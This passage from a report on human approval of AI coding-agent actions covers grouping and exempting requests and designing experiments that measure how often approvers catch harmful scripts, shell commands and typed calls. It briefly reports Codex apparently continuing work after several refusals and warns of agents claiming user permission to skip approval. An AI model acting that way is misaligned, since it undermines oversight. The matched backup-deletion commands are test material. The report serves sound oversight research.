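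Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions automatically, returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### Grouping, exempting and reserving requests

Wang and colleagues found that every method products then used to reduce requests either widened what the agent could do unchecked or depended on a correctly configured sandbox. A designer therefore has to choose which actions can safely go ahead without a person:

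| Form | Put in one request | Run without asking | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Code for one job, short enough to read | Scripts confined to a sandbox, working on copies and without network access | Applying deletions to the original files; sending data out |
| Shell command | A few simple steps on the same target | Specific read-only commands | Deleting, overwriting, sending data or running unfamiliar code |
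| Typed call | Many calls to one function, with a list of targets | Reads of ordinary data; changes within fixed limits on the arguments | New recipients, large amounts, deletions and arguments that the software can't explain |

In the archive example, the typed calls offer the most room for improvement. The software could let the 20 copies and 20 checks run without asking, provided the copies can go only to the company's archive and can't replace anything there. That leaves 20 deletions to approve. If the harmful step is one of them, an approver with the trial's early refusal rate catches it 17% of the time, hardly better than the original 15%. If it is equally likely to be any of the 60 steps, the chance falls to 5.7%, because the approver never sees two-thirds of them. Similarly, in simulations by Kodathala and colleagues where approvers tired over a session, fewer requests helped only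 if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

In tests by Kodathala and colleagues with simulated approvers, software that asked only about consequential typed calls averaged 0.75 requests per task across 97 harmless tasks. The researchers also warn against letting an agent skip a request by claiming that the user asked for the action. A program has to determine whether an exemption applies without relying on the agent's claim.

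The 20 deletions could then go into one request that lists each client, the number of files and the result of the check. Someone who knows the clients could notice a current client in the list, which might be harder when reviewing the names one at a time. The software should put any client with recent activity or a failed check at the top, since people can skim a list without reading it carefully, just as they can click through separate requests.

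Asking for a single approval at the end can slow the work down. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people did multi-step tasks with an agent. They finished 13.54% sooner when they could confirm its work at intermediate points than when they confirmed it only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. An early mistake can ruin all the later steps, so checking partway through saves work. The study doesn't show that people caught more harmful actions. For the archive, the result suggests asking the user to confirm the list of former clients before the agent copies anything.

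Exemptions for typed calls can be narrower than those for scripts, because the software can limit each argument. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only while later calls stay within set limits on the tool and its arguments. A user could let the agent email the auditor without approval but still require it for emails to anyone else. The rule also needs to limit attachments, because the agent could send the auditor the wrong file. Enforcing a similar rule for Python would require predicting what arbitrary code will do, so a sandbox is the better way to exempt scripts.

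Teams could agree on these rules, as Wu and colleagues recommend. In their survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom agents received, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. So if individuals set their own rules, the same deletion may need approval on one person's computer but not on another's.

A refusal should also affect standing permissions. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after several refusals but kept working, and that it was unclear whether it was respecting those refusals. If an approver refuses a typed call that deletes a client's files, a standing permission to run Python shouldn't let the agent delete them with a script. The software could pause such permissions for the rest of the task, or ask the approver whether the refusal covers only that call or any attempt to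 delete those files.

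## Testing which form lets people catch more harm

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judge the same harmful effect presented as a script, a shell command and a typed call. Among the closest studies, Hossain and colleagues varied how much of an action people saw, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* varied how people gave permission. *Options, Not Clicks* had 16 people approve typed calls, but it measured how broad a permission they chose, not how much harm they caught.

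Anthropic's trial had most of what this test needs: a hidden purpose, coding work and one dangerous request per person. But every dangerous request was a shell command. A researcher could test which form lets people catch more harm by extending that design to scripts and typed tool calls.

### One mistake in three forms

The three faulty backup requests used so far wouldn't make a fair test, because they do different damage. The shell command deletes every database copy, while the script and the typed call keep last night's copy. If people refused the shell command more often, they could be reacting to the greater damage rather than the form.

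Matched requests would delete exactly the same files, ideally because of the same mistake. In this set, the agent has written 30 hours instead of 30 days each time:

| Form | Harmful request | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | `find /backups -type f -mmin +1800 -delete` | `+43200` instead of `+1800` |
| Script | The earlier script, with `age * 60 * 60` | `age * 24 * 60 * 60` |
| Typed call | `delete_backups(location="/backups", older_than_hours=30)` | `older_than_hours=720` |

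The option `-mmin` counts minutes, so 1,800 means 30 hours. With 45 nights of backups in the folder, each harmful request deletes 88 of the 90 files, and each twin deletes the 30 the user wanted deleted. The twins show whether people are responding to the mistake or just dislike deletions.

Wu and colleagues used twins in the same way to test Caper, but their twins differed only in code that the request didn't show. To test reading, the twins must differ in something shown on the screen. A typed call with the opaque identifier rp-7f3a is still worth including as a fourth form, with its results reported separately.

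Whoever writes the requests can decide the result without meaning to. The typed call above includes its unit, while an approver reading the shell command has to know what `-mmin` means and divide 1,800 by 60. That may be a real advantage of typed calls, but a different harm could just as easily favour the shell. Testing about a dozen harms, including overwritten files, leaked data and overly broad permissions, would be safer. In the study of the simulated assistant, people who judged every action approved a public post about the user's travels 21% of the time and an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time. A test using only one of those actions would be a poor measure of approval in general.

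Real agents' output is the best source of requests. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared agents on the same tasks with a shell, a programmatic interface and typed tools. Agents with a shell usually combined commands, even when they also had typed tools. On one set of tasks, their shell calls often contained long embedded programs. One-line commands may therefore not resemble much of what approvers see. Researchers should also count a request as a script if the approver has to read a program, even if the agent sent it through the shell.

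All three forms should carry the same description from the agent, such as "Delete backups older than 30 days", and reviewers should see all of the script's code and the typed call's arguments. Otherwise the test would compare how the actions are displayed rather than the forms themselves.

Matching excludes some mistakes, such as grouping "and" and "or" wrongly, which has no equivalent in a typed call with separate fields. The experiment would show which form people judge most accurately, but not which form leads agents to make fewer harmful requests.

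### One harmful request in an hour of work

Participants could spend an hour fixing bugs with a coding agent and be paid for finishing. Software would randomly assign each person one form for the whole session. Among about 50 requests, each person would see one harmful request and the harmless twin of a different harmful request, so nobody could compare a harmful request with its own twin. The two would appear at random points, in either order.

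Harmful requests have to be rare in the test because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of requests that are harmful. This would show whether one form keeps its advantage as harm becomes rarer, but each additional share tested requires another full set of participants.

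As in Anthropic's trial, only the text on the screen should change, so that approving the request can't do any damage. One improvement would be to make the harmful request threaten the bug fixes the participant has just finished, so that they have something to lose.

A study has to keep assigning people to groups at random until recruitment ends, because later recruits may differ from earlier ones. In the study of the simulated assistant, the researcher at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for only one group to even out the numbers. The paper therefore also reports results for the original sample.

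Researchers also have to exclude careless or fake participants without excluding careless approvers. For their survey of developers, Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They dropped 251 that were completed too quickly and another five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. In an approval test, researchers shouldn't drop people for approving quickly, because those people are the most likely to miss harm. They can instead screen participants by the quality of their bug fixes, using rules published before any data is collected.

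### Comparing whole tasks

Giving every group 50 requests allows a fair comparison of the forms, but in real use one script can replace many typed calls. A second version of the experiment should give every group the same tasks and let the number of requests vary.

Suppose an experiment has ten tasks, each of which archives the files of two former clients in three steps per client. People who review scripts answer one request per task, those who review shell commands answer two, and those who review typed calls answer six. In the eighth task, one of the clients is still a current client. Before that task begins, the three groups have answered 7, 14 and 42 requests. If the people reviewing typed calls are tired by then, that should count against typed calls, because reviewing them requires answering more requests.

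The main outcome is whether the current client's files are lost. An approver might refuse the copy, the check or the deletion, but saving the files counts as one success however many steps the approver refuses. Researchers should also record how much of the necessary work gets done, as the study of the simulated assistant did.

Typed calls could well let people catch more harm than the other forms on single requests but less over a whole task. In that case, someone choosing a form for a product should rely on the whole-task results and use the single-request results to improve the display.

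### What to record

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Refusals of the harmful request |
| False blocks | Refusals of the harmless twin, and of ordinary requests |
| Time | Seconds from display to answer, and total time spent on approvals |
| Reason for refusal | A short comment with every "No" |
| Understanding | What the person says would have changed |

Asking people what they understood straight after the harmful request would give away the test's purpose. It is better to wait until the session ends, show them both the harmful request and its twin again, and ask about each, "What would be different on the computer after this ran?" Someone who approved the harmful request but can now explain the damage probably didn't read it properly the first time, and might be helped by getting fewer requests. Someone who still can't explain it probably couldn't have caught it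 by reading, and might be helped by a clearer display. Being asked the question does make people suspect that something was wrong, so they will find more on the second look than they would have at work.

Asking people how much control they felt they had can't replace measuring how much harm they catch. In the study of the simulated assistant, these ratings didn't differ reliably between groups, although one group blocked much less overreach than another.

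People can refuse a harmful request without noticing the harm, so the reason for each refusal matters. Suppose 36 of 134 people refuse the harmful request as a shell command, and 36 of 134 refuse it as a typed call. Of those who refuse the shell command, 12 mention recent backups, and the other 24 dislike `find` or don't want the agent to delete anything. Of those who refuse the typed call, 30 mention recent backups. The catch rates are the same, but most of the people who refused the shell command would probably have refused its harmless twin too.

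Researchers should therefore report the total number of refusals and, separately, the number that name the actual harm. Two people can sort the comments independently, without knowing which came from twins. The count of refusals that name the harm will be somewhat too low, because a person who sees the danger may just type "no". The comments can also show whether people are refusing one action or a whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between the two.

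### How many people the test needs

The number of people per form depends on the two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, that the test has to tell apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if two forms were equally good, the test would report a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. To tell Anthropic's 13.6% from a rate twice as high:

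n = 7.85 × (0.1175 + 0.1980) / 0.0185 ≈ 134

Three forms need 402 people. But three forms also make three pairs, and each pair is another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them replaces 1.96 with 2.39 and raises the numbers by about a third:

| Catch rates to tell apart | People per form, one comparison | People per form, three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% and 40.8% | 39 | 51 |
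| 13.6% and 27.2% | 134 | 179 |
| 13.6% and 20.4% | 476 | 634 |
| 13.6% and 18.6% | 845 | 1,127 |

Detecting a difference of 6.8 points instead of 13.6 takes about three and a half times as many people. A trial as large as Anthropic's, split three ways, could reliably detect a rise from 13.6% to about 21.6% in a single comparison. The number of people needed also depends on the starting rate. If people already caught 45% of harmful requests, detecting a 13.6-point improvement would take 208 people per form.

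Giving each person several harmful requests reduces the number of people needed by less than one might expect, because a careless person tends to miss them all. If a test with one harmful request per person needs n people, a test with m per person needs n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m, where ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With four harmful requests each and a correlation of 0.3, the test would need 64 people per form instead of 134. But each person would then have to review 200 requests to keep harmful ones at one in 50, and anyone who noticed one harmful request would be watching for the next.

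These numbers are enough to estimate catch rates, but not to estimate the false-block rate precisely. If 4 of 134 people refused the twin, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 7.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests add information, but many come from the same people.

Recruitment also adds to the cost because some responses are discarded. Wu and colleagues kept 79 of the 91 survey responses from Prolific, a paid research panel, but only 124 of the 492 from social media and referrals. At those rates, getting 402 usable participants would require recruiting about 460 people from the panel or 1,600 through social media and referrals.

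### A smaller test for one team

A team of ten is too small to rank the three forms. Even if one person in ten refused a harmful script and six in ten refused the matching typed call, the difference would just miss significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). A team that size can still show that an approval step is failing. If all ten approve a harmful request, the true catch rate is probably below 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

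The team could start by showing colleagues a dozen requests in the tool's real dialog, half of them harmful, and asking them to find the harm. If colleagues can't find it when that is their only task, they won't find it while busy, and the team should fix the display before testing anything else.

The next step is to plant a request during normal work. A developer takes a real request from the agent, changes one detail to make it harmful, and shows the approver the changed text instead. If the approver says yes, the software records the answer and runs the original, harmless action. The changed version must never reach a system that could run it. Over several weeks, each person might see one planted request and one harmless counterpart.

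Teams that prefer a practice environment can build one with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing language models. An example in the institute's *Tool Approval* sends shell and Python calls to a person and approves all other calls automatically. To compare the forms, the team would send typed calls to the person too.

### What planted tests teach people

Airports have for years tested screeners with software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage, partly because real threats are so rare. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the planted images are meant to improve screeners' ability to find threats, give them feedback and measure their performance. These aims conflict if a team wants to know how people behave without tests, because frequent planted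 requests may make approvers more alert. A catch rate measured this way could therefore be too high for a team that doesn't use planted requests.

Planted images can also look wrong. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of them, 34% appeared to contain a visual fault or an unrealistic scene. In a typical complaint, one screener described a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners may learn to look for signs of a planted image rather than for weapons.

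A request to delete backups while the agent is restyling a web page would have the same fault. Approvers might learn to refuse whatever looks out of place and still miss `age * 60 * 60` in a script they had asked for. Creating the harmful request by changing one detail of a genuine one reduces this risk.

Companies run a similar test when they send employees fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to steal passwords. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of one company for 15 months. Some of those who fell for a fake email saw a page explaining their mistake, with optional training. This made them more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because it gave them a false sense that the company was protecting them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes contradictory findings on such training, and notes that in recent studies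 that did find an improvement, most participants hadn't read the material. Showing reviewers a page of advice after they miss a harmful request therefore may not help.

It also should not use a few planted requests to judge individuals. Someone who misses two may be careless, or may have received two hard ones. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) explains that repeated clicks on fake phishing emails are hard to interpret because the records mix lasting differences between people with real changes in their behaviour. The companies running these tests also assign training based on earlier failures, which makes the effect of the training hard to isolate.

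The most useful part of the phishing exercise may have been a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees used it throughout the study, and their thousands of reports revealed hundreds of real attacks that the company hadn't seen before. An approval request could have a similar button, so that one person who spots a dangerous function can protect colleagues who use the same tool.

People have to be told the truth when they consent, but not what they are expected to catch. Participants in the study of the simulated assistant were told that it was about collaboration with an AI assistant, which was true but didn't mention overreach. An ethics board should also review an outside experiment's plan to hide its purpose. At work, managers can announce months ahead that some requests will be tests, without saying when. They can also agree with staff on how to use the results and promise that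 individual scores won't affect anyone's job.

The researcher should debrief each participant as soon as their session ends, starting by saying that nothing harmful ran, because someone who approved a deletion may believe they destroyed real files. The researcher then shows them the planted request, explains why the study's purpose was secret, and lets them withdraw their answers. Colleagues in a small team will talk to each other, so the researcher should test them all within a short period and debrief them together afterwards, but should still immediately debrief anyone worried about damage they think they caused.

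Regular tests also create a danger, because an approver who mistakes a strange request for a test may approve it to get on with their work. Staff need a rule to treat every request as real. Whoever handles reports needs a list of the planted requests so that they can tell at once whether a reported request is a test.
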